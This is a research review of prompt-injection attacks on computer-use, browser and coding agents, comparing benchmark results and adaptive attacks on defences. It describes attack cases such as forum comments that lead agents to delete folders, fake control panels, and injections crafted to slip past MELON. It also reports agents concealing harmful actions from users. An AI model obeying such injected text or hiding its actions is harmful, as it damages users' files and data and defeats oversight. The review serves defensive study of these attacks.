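An agent with a command line can carry an attack from a web page onto the user's own computer. Suppose a user wants termcolor, a small software package that prints coloured text, and asks a computer-use agent to install it by following a forum post. Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *RedTeamCUA*, tested an attack on this task that works as follows:

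1. The agent opens the post in the browser. An attacker has added a comment claiming that a certain system folder conflicts with the new version and has to go first.
2. The agent takes a screenshot, which shows the comment.
3. The model mistakes the deletion for a step in the installation and outputs a command that deletes the folder.
4. The program around the model passes the command to the computer's terminal, and the operating system runs it.
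5. The agent installs termcolor, as the user asked.

The browser's protections all worked, but they didn't stop this attack. Browsers run a page's scripts in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where they can't open the user's files or start other programs, but this attack didn't need a script. The browser displayed a comment, the agent's screenshot copied the words out of the browser, and the model turned them into a command. The same-origin policy didn't help either, because it governs exchanges between websites, not between a website and a terminal.

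The operating system doesn't stop the attack, because it sets a program's permissions largely by the account it runs under, and the agent runs under the user's account. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents to operating systems, describes this as a confused deputy in the original sense. Unlike an agent, a protected operating system doesn't let outside data decide what runs next. Choi and colleagues point out in their work on coding agents that a shared document or a GitHub comment would work as well for the attacker as a forum post.

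Screening an agent's actions one at a time is also hard. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) observe that every click looks equally harmless, because its effect depends on what is under the pointer. One click may land on an application's toolbar and the next on a button that an attacker controls.

Developers combine these powers because they are useful together. When the Qwen team at Alibaba gave its computer-use model a command line, the average number of turns per task fell from 63.6 to 49.1, according to *Qwen-CUA* (2026), though the model's score also fell slightly, from 58.7 to 55.1. In *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 use the desktop, a command line and file tools together.

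### A test that joins websites to a computer

Earlier test environments mostly covered either websites or a computer, so researchers couldn't use them to follow an attack from one to the other. Liao and colleagues built a sandbox that joins the two. It contains a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the researchers can reset after each test. The machine's browser connects to private copies of OwnCloud (document sharing), a forum modelled on Reddit, and RocketChat (a workplace chat similar to Slack). The attacker can write only where ordinary users can, such as in a comment, a message or a shared file.

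The researchers paired nine ordinary tasks, such as installing software or changing a setting, with 24 goals for the attacker. Each pair came in four versions, because the user's request could be vague or specific and the attacker's text could be in plain language or code. This gave 864 cases. The attacker's goals belong to three classes that computer security has long used:

- **Confidentiality:** sending the attacker a private file, such as a list of contacts or a login key.
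- **Integrity:** deleting files, altering them, or locking them in an encrypted archive.
- **Availability:** making the computer harder to use, for example by filling its disk with 10,000 files or stopping a service.

In the main test, the agent started at the hostile content because GPT-4o often failed to find the right page by itself, and researchers can't measure how well an agent resists an attack it never meets. They ran each case three times and counted an attack as completed if it succeeded at least once. A program checked what had happened on the machine, for example whether a file had disappeared. Separately, a language model judged whether the agent had tried to carry out the attack.

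| Agent | Attacks attempted | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4% | 31.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| Operator, all checks approved | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| Operator | 14.1% | 7.6% |

These models came out between May 2024 and February 2025. Operator asked the user before taking critical actions and paused when it suspected an injection. The researchers assumed that an attentive user would then stop the attack, and the version with all checks approved represents an inattentive user. The rates are also higher because an attack counts as successful if it works in any of three runs. Attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in all three runs in only 21.6% of cases.

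The gap between attempts and completions was widest for theft. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to send the attacker a file in at least half of the theft cases on OwnCloud and the forum, but no agent completed a theft on either platform. Stealing a file takes more steps than deleting a folder, which takes one command, because the agent has to open the file, copy its contents and post them somewhere. On RocketChat, where the agent only had to send a message, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 26.7% of the thefts.

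The user's request also affected the results. When the user asked the agent only to find the right command and report it, the two computer-use versions of Claude completed none of the attacks and Operator completed about 0.5%, but GPT-4o still completed 37%. All these agents could run commands but had instructions not to, so the result shows that most of them followed an explicit limit, not that they were unable to do harm.

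### Why completed harm can rise with competence

Liao and colleagues then had agents start at the beginning of the task and find the page themselves. They chose 50 cases in which attacks had succeeded most often, so the rates are higher than they would be across all 864. Attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in all 50 cases when it started at the hostile content, but in only 25 when it had to find it first. For Operator, the attack success rate fell from 46% to 10%.

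For this test the latest version of the paper adds four newer Claude models, and the researchers inspected every run by hand. Their counts make it possible to separate an agent's skill from its resistance. An attack does harm only if the agent reaches the hostile text, tries to obey it, and manages to finish:

P(harm) = P(reach) × P(obey | reach) × P(finish | obey)

| Agent | Released | Reached the text | Tried to obey | Finished | Attack success rate |
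|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, all checks approved | January 2025 | 39 of 50 | 23 of 39 | 21 of 23 | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 35 of 50 | 32 of 35 | 25 of 32 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 39 of 50 | 30 of 39 | 24 of 30 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 44 of 46 | 39 of 44 | 38 of 39 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 25 of 25 | 50% |

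Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 tried to follow the hostile text at almost the same rate, in 91% and 89% of the cases where they reached it. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet got lost in 15 cases and botched the attack in seven more, while Opus 4.5 failed in these ways in only three cases in total. The newer model's greater skill therefore accounts for nearly all of the rise from 50% to 83%.

Opus 4.6 was more skilled still, and never got lost or failed to finish. Its rate fell because it recognized the attack in half of the cases and carried on with the user's task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a rate of 60%, and would perhaps have had a higher one if ten of its runs hadn't stopped abruptly. (The abstract of *RedTeamCUA* on the website of the ICLR conference still gives an older maximum of 50%.)

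This is a small sample, mostly from one company's models, and every attack used the same basic wording. But the arithmetic applies more generally. If a developer improves an agent's skill without changing its obedience, completed attacks become more common, so a low rate of completed attacks for an unskilled agent is no evidence that its successor will be safe.

Some newer tests try to keep inability from passing for safety. *Harness Matters* (2026) pairs each attack with a harmless task that needs the same kind of interaction, and credits an agent with resisting the attack only if it can do the harmless task. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a test of phone agents, leaves out cases in which the agent lacked the skill to reach the hostile content:

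attack success rate = attacked cases / (all cases − cases not reached)

It also counts partly completed attacks. If the table above similarly counted every attempt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would score 91% and Opus 4.5 89%, so the older model would look slightly worse. Those scores would fairly reflect how often each model obeyed the attacker, but would hide which model did more damage.

Later models have done better on the same test. *Qwen-CUA* reports attack success rates of 0.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 15.6% for GPT-5.5, 16.4% for Qwen-CUA itself and 36.6% for its predecessor, Qwen3.7. Qwen-CUA completed more of its users' tasks than Qwen3.7 and fewer than half as many attacks, so skill and safety can improve together. Lack of skill may still make some results look safer than they are. GPT-5.5 completed 31.2% of its users' tasks and 4.2% of the attacks on RocketChat, but all of its users' tasks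 and 37.2% of the attacks on OwnCloud. On the forum, however, it completed 95.8% of tasks and only 5.6% of attacks, so lack of skill can't explain the low attack rate there.

Attackers can succeed much more often if they revise the text after a failed attempt. In *SIR*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 50 random forum cases from RedTeamCUA and allowed up to ten attempts at each. The original wording succeeded in 16% of cases against Claude Opus 4.6, 4% against Opus 4.8 and none against Gemini 3.5 Flash, while revised texts succeeded in 54%, 24% and 28%. (Liao and colleagues' rate for Opus 4.6 was higher, at 50%, partly because their 50 cases were especially dangerous.) The attacker revised the text using detailed records of each failed run. Someone who only plants a comment wouldn't have those records without first testing the agent privately.

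### Visible attacks on five platforms

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested 306 attack cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. The attacker's text was visible on the page, where a person would usually notice it, but the researchers assumed that the user had left the agent to work alone. About 72% of the cases needed access to the computer, for example to find a file with bank details and enter them in a form, while the rest needed only a browser. In more than half of the cases, the attacker wanted both to steal information and to make an unauthorized change.

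The computer-use agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The six browser agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. The newest of these models, GPT-5, dates from August 2025. The table shows the lowest and highest share of attacks completed in each group.

| Platform | Form of the attack | Computer-use agents | Browser agents |
|---|---|---|---|
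| Amazon | Pop-up | 4.4–31.7% | 73.7–100% |
| Booking.com | Pop-up | 12.2–36.7% | 75.4–98.3% |
| BBC News | Pop-up | 0–16.7% | 49.1–96.5% |
| Messenger | Chat message | 46.2–51.3% | 16.7–76.7% |
| Email | Email | 37.2–44.9% | 30–50% |

The paper's headline figures, 51% for computer-use agents and 100% for browser agents, are the highest attack completion rates in each group. The gap isn't evidence that gaining a command line makes an agent safer, because the two groups faced different cases and Anthropic's computer-use software had extra protection against injections that the browser agents lacked. Browser agents also didn't always have the higher rate. As a browser agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed every attack on Amazon but only 16.7% on Messenger, compared with 46.2% on Messenger as a computer-use agent.

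Here too, agents attempted more attacks than they completed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as a computer-use agent, attempted 59.4% of the attacks on Booking.com and completed 36.7%. An incomplete attack can still do harm, because an agent that uploads a file and then fails to delete the original has already leaked it.

Attacks worked better when they resembled the user's task. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 96.7% of the email attacks when the user had asked it to reply to messages, but only 16.7% when the user had asked for summaries. A request to send something is more similar to replying to messages than to summarizing them.

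Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, repeated 50 runs of VPI-Bench on newer models. The agents tried to obey 1 of 30 pop-ups and 5 of 20 texts placed in the page's own content. Login pages limited most of those five attempts. The 100% result on Amazon is therefore weak evidence about pop-ups today.

The improvement may not extend to agents that mainly run commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all 140 of Saban's handwritten attacks on longer browser tasks. When the same models worked as coding agents and loaded hostile "skill files", attacks succeeded in up to 100% of cases for Claude and 79% for GPT-5.4. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a coding agent is supposed to follow the instructions in a skill file, but people do download such files from strangers.

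### Harm that looks like part of the job

Deleting a system folder is conspicuous and usually gains the attacker nothing. *Invisible Ink Threats* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, August 2026) studied requests that blend in with the user's task. For instance, an agent following installation instructions might also install an extra package, star the attacker's project on a code-sharing site, or post a file's contents as a reply.

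The researchers wrote 444 cases for the three platforms in RedTeamCUA and placed seven agents directly at the hostile content. GPT-5.1 accepted 51.8% of the injected goals when the user's request was vague and 36.9% when the user had spelled out the procedure. The rate fell from 75.2% to 45.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 90.5% to 73.9% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Injected requests for an extra download succeeded 63.2% of the time, compared with 31.2% for requests to post or star something, probably because downloading is already part of installing software.

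These are rates of attempted attacks, since the researchers counted an agent's intention to obey whether or not it finished. Some cases are less mild than the paper's theme suggests and ask for login keys or for software from an untrusted source. Still, the high rates show that an agent that has learned to refuse destructive commands may accept less obvious ones.

Attacks succeeded more often when agents could ask the user for confirmation. The researchers tested this by letting four agents consult a language model that played a novice user. The attack success rate rose in all eight combinations of agent and platform, by 7.8 percentage points on average, and doubled for GPT-5.1 on the forum, from 21.2% to 42.4%. The simulated user usually approved about three-quarters of the requests, and three real people without technical expertise approved between 68.5% and 77.1%.

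The increase is less certain than the approval rate. Most of the percentages fit 33 cases per combination, so the smallest increases, of about three points, amount to a single case. The researchers also picked combinations with relatively low initial rates, which tend to rise when measured again. But a check that approves most attacks is weak protection even if it doesn't cause the increase.

### What the user can undo

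A user who receives a wrong answer, such as a false account number, can still check it against an old invoice before paying. A wrong purchase takes effect immediately. Depending on the shop, the user can often cancel the order or return the kettle, but this takes some time and may incur a fee. Money transferred to a criminal's account may be impossible to recover.

A file deleted from the command line normally skips the recycle bin, so without a backup it may be gone for good. A small alteration can be worse than a deletion because it's harder to notice. One of the attacks in RedTeamCUA removes the last line of a document, and by the time the user notices, newer backups may have replaced the intact copy. Cao and colleagues suggest that operating systems should distinguish an agent's actions from its user's, so that they can block an agent's deletions or require further verification.

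The three classes of harm differ in how far the user can undo them. After an attack on availability, the user can usually restart the service or clear the disk. After an attack on integrity, the user can restore a sound copy if one exists. A loss of confidentiality is permanent, because nobody can recall a file once the attacker has it. The user can replace a stolen login key, but the attacker may already have used it to set up lasting access to the computer.

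Discovering an attack quickly limits the damage, but users have little reason to look for one when the agent still finishes their task. In Liao and colleagues' 50 end-to-end cases, this happened every time an attack on Operator or Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded. Xiong and colleagues found the same in 87.5% to 100% of successful attacks, depending on the model.

Theft is the hardest of these harms to undo, and it's also the one early agents most often attempted but failed to complete. If later agents still obey the hostile text, their greater skill will matter most for theft.

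## Is the same model easier to attack when it acts than when it reads?

An injection that misleads an agent usually does more harm than one that misleads a system that only reads, but it doesn't follow that the agent is easier to mislead. Suppose a model reads a hostile kettle review while summarizing reviews for a user, and the next day it reads the same review while shopping for that user. The question is how these two probabilities compare:

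P(misled | same text, the model can only answer)

P(misled | same text, the model can act)

The same model could be either easier or harder to attack when it acts than when it reads. An agent works with a longer and messier context and has to keep choosing its next step, so injected text that suggests one may seem like part of the task. But developers have the most reason to train a model against injections where they can do the most damage, which might leave it better defended as an agent than as a summarizer.

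Both probabilities are per text, so they leave out the agent's greater chance of meeting hostile text in the first place.

### Harmful requests to a chatbot and a web agent

Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) made an early comparison of one model in both roles in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* They gave GPT-4o ten harmful requests, three times each. They tested it as an ordinary chatbot and inside OpenHands, an open-source agent platform, where it could operate imitations of sites such as Gmail, LinkedIn and Instagram.

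The chatbot refused every time. The agent went ahead without refusing in 14 of 30 runs, the paper's headline figure of 46.6%, but completed the harmful task in 10 runs. People read each run and sorted it by how far the model had gone, from an outright refusal to a completed harmful action. Because the chatbot had no way to complete a task, the fairest comparison is how often each produced a workable harmful plan. The agent did so 10 times and the chatbot never did.

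To find out where the difference came from, the researchers started with the chatbot and added the agent's components one by one:

| Setup | Refused outright | Did not refuse | Workable harmful plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Request also placed in the system prompt | 28 | 2 | 2 |
| Actions chosen one step at a time | 22 | 8 | 8 |
| Page views and a record of past actions (the full agent) | 16 | 14 | 10 |

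Each row keeps the components from the rows above it. Chiang and colleagues blame three factors, which correspond roughly to the three additions.

One difference is how the agent receives its goal. OpenHands copies the user's request into the system prompt, the opening part of the input, where developers normally put general instructions. The researchers suspect that safety training prepares a model less well to refuse harmful requests there than in the user's part of the conversation. OpenHands also has a model paraphrase the request first, which can make it sound milder. Removing the paraphrasing produced four more refusals, but the number of completed harmful tasks stayed the same.

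How the agent chooses actions also matters. Writing a manipulative email involves opening a form, filling in an address and typing some text, and most of these steps look harmless by themselves. The model failed to refuse in 8 runs when it chose one step at a time, compared with 5 when it had to plan the whole sequence in advance.

The last factor is what the agent observes. Its context fills up with page contents and a record of its own actions, which may distract it from the nature of the request. In some runs, the agent said it couldn't help but then carried on with the task.

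The overall gap is too large to be an accident, but the contribution of each component is much less certain. Placing the request in the system prompt changed the outcome of only two runs. The test used ten requests with three runs each, so the rate rises by ten percentage points if the model starts accepting just one more request in all three runs. The components also interact. Choosing actions step by step made no difference when the request was only in the user's part of the conversation, so it doesn't account for a fixed share of the gap.

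The imitation websites affected the results too. On real websites the agent refused outright in only 3 of 30 runs, but it completed just one harmful task, apparently because real pages were too complicated for it. In RedTeamCUA, the same gap between willingness and skill made some early agents look safer than they were.

### Harmful users and hostile pages

In each run of the experiment, the harmful request came from the user, and the model had to refuse it because of its content. The experiment did not test whether the model would follow instructions injected by a hostile page, which it should ignore even if they ask for something innocent.

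This limits how much of the explanation applies to attacks from web pages. Someone who writes a kettle review can't normally place it in the agent's system prompt, so the first factor mostly doesn't apply. The other two might still apply, because an agent works step by step and accumulates a long record no matter who wrote the hostile text. *WebTrap* gives some support for this, since its attack worked better when the researchers split it into parts that each looked harmless. But Chiang and colleagues didn't test an injection, so their 46.6% is not an estimate of how often a web page can hijack an agent.

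It is also an old measure of how models respond to harmful users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the testing report published with the model in July, includes 112 harmful tasks for agents that operate a computer, such as collecting information about private individuals. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of them and Opus 4.8 refused 81.7%. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, Opus 5 refused 89% of malicious requests.

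Some gap between chatbots and agents may remain. As a chatbot, Opus 5 declined all 300 harmful requests in a test about elections. But a request for election disinformation may be easier to recognize than a request to compile a file on someone. Only a test with the same requests in both roles could show whether any gap comes from the role or from the type of request.

### Coding, computer use and browser use

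The same card reports how often injections succeeded on three surfaces, or kinds of settings where an agent works. The rates are per attempt and exclude Anthropic's added safeguards, which lower most of them. The models had extended thinking turned on, which let them reason at length before acting.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
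| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |

Three of the four models did worst in the browser. For Mythos 5, a highly capable model that Anthropic doesn't offer in its ordinary chat app, the browser rate was 66 times the coding rate. The columns come from three different tests, so these differences don't by themselves show that web pages are especially likely to mislead models.

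The attackers differed across the tests. The coding test used Shade, a program from the security company Gray Swan that learns to write better injections. Shade had practised on these scenarios against an earlier set of models. In the computer-use test, it optimized its attacks directly against the test cases. The browser attacks came from professional red-teamers, whose job is to break into systems. Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a slightly smaller version of the browser test, in which the red-teamers first developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7. If that was also true in July, it could help explain why Opus 4.8, a close relative, did so badly, though it would not obviously explain Mythos 5's result.

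The number of scenarios also differed, with 40 for coding, 14 for computer use and 129 for the browser. Anthropic picked the browser scenarios so that the agent always saw the attack. With only 14 computer-use scenarios, one easy case can decide the result. All the successful computer-use attacks on Opus 5, about 15 out of 2,800, occurred in a single scenario.

Comparisons by scenario depend on the number of attempts, and the attacker had 200 at each coding and computer-use scenario but only 10 at each browser scenario. The attacker succeeded at least once against Opus 5 in 13 of 40 coding scenarios (33%), 1 of 14 computer-use scenarios (7%) and 11 of 129 browser scenarios (9%). The browser looks much safer than coding by this measure, but the attacker had twenty times as many attempts at each coding scenario. Even the ranking by success rate per attempt is unstable for Opus 5, whose browser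 rate is slightly below its coding rate in the figures that Anthropic revised in September.

A more robust finding is that a model's resistance on one surface poorly predicts its resistance on another. Mythos 5 was more resistant than Opus 5 in coding but far less resistant in the browser. Extended thinking lowered Opus 4.8's attack success rate in coding from 17.44% to 7.03% but raised it in the browser from 17.8% to 31.5%. This comparison is better controlled than most because the model and the set of scenarios stayed the same within each test. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model has a single level of susceptibility to attack that acting raises or lowers.

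### When another model gives the answer

The surfaces rank differently in the newer results for Fable 5.1. Without safeguards specific to prompt injection, attacks succeeded in 9.26% of coding attempts, 2.64% of browser attempts and 0.07% of computer-use attempts. Most of the coding rate comes from a different model, so it doesn't show that coding is the most dangerous surface for Fable 5.1.

Fable 5.1 has filters intended to prevent misuse for hacking or biological weapons. When a request triggers one, an older Claude model answers instead. In the coding test, that model, Opus 4.8, answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests it handled. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and no attacks succeeded in those.

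Older models also took over in about 16% of the browser attempts, and those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. In the attempts that Fable 5.1 handled alone, the attack success rate works out to a little under 1%.

The higher figures are the relevant ones for someone using the product, because an attacker doesn't care which model answers. But they are poor evidence that writing code makes Fable 5.1 easier to mislead. The 369 coding requests aren't a fair sample of the attacks either, because the filters had already removed the ones that looked most like hacking.

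### A public competition

A better comparison would use attacks from one source and judge them by one standard. Gray Swan organized a competition that came closer to this, working with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, 8,648 of which succeeded.

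The competition had 41 scenarios. Eighteen involved tool use, in which an agent calls functions to do things like search an inbox or place an order, and gets text back. Fifteen involved coding and eight involved computer use. A typical scenario worked like this:

1. The participant sees a conversation already in progress. A user has asked an agent to check for urgent emails, and the agent has fetched the inbox. One part of it is blank, such as the body of a marketing email.
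2. The participant knows what the agent has to do for the attack to count, for example mark an email about an important contract deadline as read, and fills in the blank to bring this about.
3. The model continues from there. It has one turn, but it can call several tools during that turn.
4. In most scenarios, a program checks whether the agent took the harmful action, and a language model judges whether the agent's final answer conceals it.

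Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, but they could watch how it responded and try again before submitting an attack for judging. They also saw the whole conversation, which a stranger on the web would not, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind.

The need for concealment also affects the rates. For a scenario that uses both checks, an attack succeeds with probability

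P(success) = P(harmful action) × P(concealed | harmful action)

Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those, which gives an overall attack success rate of 8.5%, the highest of any model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest overall rate, 0.5%, but it concealed only about 24% of its harmful actions, so it must have taken the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Because the published success rates count only concealed actions, they understate how often the attackers misled the agents. They better measure how often a user who reads only the final answer would have had no warning.

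Across all models, attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on tool use, 3.13% on computer use and 2.51% on coding. There were enough attempts to rule out chance, but the comparison wasn't controlled well enough to attribute the differences to the type of task alone. Participants could choose which models and scenarios to attack. Three models couldn't process images, so they were included in the tool-use and coding scenarios but not in computer use. All three had openly available weights, and such models were generally less robust.

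The order sometimes changed within individual models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly twice as vulnerable in computer use (16.2%) as in tool use (8.9%), and Opus 4.5 was also more vulnerable in computer use (1.1%) than in tool use (0.6%). The researchers suggest that coding had the lowest rate because its scenarios came from real coding sessions and may have resembled the models' safety training.

Attack success varied much more by model than by surface. Attacks succeeded about twice as often on the most vulnerable surface as on the least vulnerable, and about 17 times as often against the most vulnerable model as against the most resistant.

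### The benchmark that grew out of it

Gray Swan has turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark for newer models. The version in the Fable 5.1 card contains 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, chosen because they worked on more than one model. Anthropic reports the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

| Surface | Competition, 13 models, per attempt | Fable 5.1, within 15 attempts |
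|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 4.82% | 0.0% |
| Coding | 2.51% | 0.3% |
| Computer use | 3.13% | 4.1% |

The two columns use different measures, so only their rankings can be compared. Tool use went from the most vulnerable surface to the least, and computer use is now clearly the most vulnerable.

This is a better comparison than the one in the Opus 5 card, because every surface has the same source of attacks and the same number of attempts. It's still weak evidence for ranking the surfaces, because only five attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 7,124 runs. The 4.1% for computer use is therefore based on at most five successes, and a few more on another surface could have changed the order. The attackers also wrote their texts for other models and never had the chance to revise them against Fable 5.1.

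Opus 4.8 again answered some of the requests, including about half of the coding runs, but this time it made no visible difference. One attack succeeded in the 1,653 runs that an older model answered, and four succeeded in the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

If computer use really is the weak spot, one reason may be that a tool labels the text it returns with its source, whereas a screenshot mixes words from the shop, a customer and an advertiser in one picture. Another may be that developers have had less practice at training models against attacks on the screen. The competition offers some indirect support for the second explanation. Dziemian and colleagues ranked the attackers' strategies on each surface and found that the most successful ones were mostly different, so a model that has learned to resist attacks through tools may still be vulnerable to those on a screen.

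Other results from the competition suggest that much of the weakness depends little on the surface. One family of nearly identical attacks used a fake control panel and the claim that the model was inside a simulation. These attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The researchers think the attacks exploit something in how models learn to follow instructions. If they're right, a model that only reads should have the same weakness.

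The pattern was similar when attacks that had worked on one model were tried on the others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, whereas attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an easy target, never worked on Opus 4.5. The hardest models to attack seem to share weaknesses with the rest, and skilled attackers can find those weaknesses.

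Anthropic followed Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The new model's system card, which Mowshowitz reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), has a section on prompt injection.

### Changing only the power to act

These injection tests cover only settings where the model can act. A coding agent can delete a file and a tool-using agent can send an email, so a low attack success rate for either may not hold for a system that only reads. Chiang and colleagues compare a chatbot with an agent, but the harmful requests in their tests come from users rather than injected text.

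A direct test would give the same model the same page, with the same injection in it, and change only whether the model can act. The injection would have to ask for something possible in both roles, such as recommending a particular kettle or including an odd word in the answer, because a system that only reads can't obey an instruction to buy something. The researchers would also have to keep the prompts alike, or they could easily mistake an effect of the prompt for an effect of being able to act. Much of the gap that Chiang and colleagues found appeared before the model could operate a website. Once they had changed the prompt and the way the model planned its actions, it had already stopped refusing in 8 of 30 runs.

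Comparing existing rates for readers and agents can't replace such a test. When Khodayari and colleagues had commercial models summarize pages containing real injections, the models followed them in under 1% of runs, compared with 31.5% for Opus 4.8 in the browser. But most of those injections were fixed phrases, while professionals devised the attacks on Opus 4.8, so most of the difference could come from the attackers.

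Cao and colleagues' VPI-Bench comes closer to making this comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted nearly all the email attacks when the user had asked it to reply to messages, but only about one in six when the user had asked for summaries. Only the task differed, since the model ran as the same kind of agent and could send email in both cases.

RedTeamCUA supports the same conclusion. When users asked only which command to use, two versions of Claude completed no attacks, even though both still had access to a command line. GPT-4o often completed the attack under the same condition. Some models therefore behave more like systems that only read when their task is to read, and giving them a task that involves acting may make them more vulnerable than giving them the tools does.

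## How far can the measured attack rates be trusted?

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that injections succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.56% of coding attempts. In September, it published rates of 2.68% and 90.93% for the same model, again in 40 coding scenarios. All three can be correct because an attack success rate depends on the test as well as the model. It varies with who attacks, how many attempts they get, which scenarios they attack, how the researchers average the results, and whether the model named in the table gave all the answers.

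### A stronger attacker

The 90.93% comes from a new version of Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks than the old one. Both versions practised on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, and both had 200 attempts at each. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with extended thinking on and without Anthropic's filters for injected text.

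| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |

The stronger attacker changed the models' ranking as well as their rates. Opus 5 had the second-lowest rate against the older attacker but the highest against the stronger one, so choosing it over Fable 5 based on the first column would have given no benefit against the stronger attacker. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 27 of the 40 scenarios with the older attacker, and in all 40 with the stronger one. The filters reduced the stronger attacker's success rate to 18.21% of attempts, but it still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

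Anthropic calls this test highly permissive and doesn't expect real attackers to do as well. It still considers the test useful for stress testing and plans to use it as its main coding benchmark.

The 90.93% also partly reflects the older Opus 4.8, because filters against misuse for hacking passed it some of the requests sent to Opus 5. The filters did the same for Fable 5.1. All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in this test came through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Some attacks did succeed against Opus 5 itself, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

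### Defences that once looked nearly perfect

Published defences have the same problem. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve of them in *The Attacker Moves Second*, some designed to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but attackers who adapted to them succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

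The title refers to the order of events. A developer publishes a defence, and then an attacker studies it and responds. Many of the original evaluations reversed this order by using collections of attacks that people had written before the defence existed. Others used general-purpose attack programs without adjusting them to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead repeated a simple loop:

1. The attacker proposes several texts.
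2. The attacker tries them on the defended system and scores the results.
3. The attacker keeps the most promising texts.
4. The attacker uses them to write the next set.

In one version of this loop, a language model rewrote the best texts in each round. In another, the researchers trained the attacking model on its successes and failures. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

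One of the defences, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Fixed attacks succeeded in as few as 1% of cases, while the adaptive search succeeded in more than 95%. One successful text presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task, so reminding the model of that task didn't help.

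Another defence, MELON, runs the model twice, first with the user's real request and then with a request to summarize what the tools returned. If the model tries to take the same action both times, MELON flags the action as coming from injected text. The search beat MELON in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked. With full knowledge of the defence, the attacker added a condition telling the model to ignore the injected instructions if it was only summarizing, and the success rate rose to 95%.

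Training a model on known attacks didn't protect it from adaptive ones either. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, succeeded 2% of the time in a fixed test and 96% of the time with the adaptive search. The most resistant of four filters that scan for hostile text still let through 71% of the adaptive attacks.

In a selected set of scenarios, the human participants succeeded in every one, the automated search in 69%, and the fixed attacks in none. The human result counts a scenario as broken if anyone in the group broke it, so it is weak evidence of what one person could do.

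These rates don't predict what would happen on the web. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power, and in the tests of filters they gave the search access to the filter's confidence about each text. They wanted to know whether someone could break each defence, and didn't measure how much effort it would take. But their results show that the original rates of 1% or 2% were poor evidence of security. They think any such test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

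### More attempts

The same attacker can have a higher success rate when given more attempts. VentureBeat describes Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface with extended thinking on. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding test, all 200 attempts failed.

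The increase is large, but much smaller than the formula for repeated independent attempts would predict. If every attempt had a 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would give the attacker a 79% chance of at least one success:

1 − (1 − 0.178)⁸ ≈ 0.79

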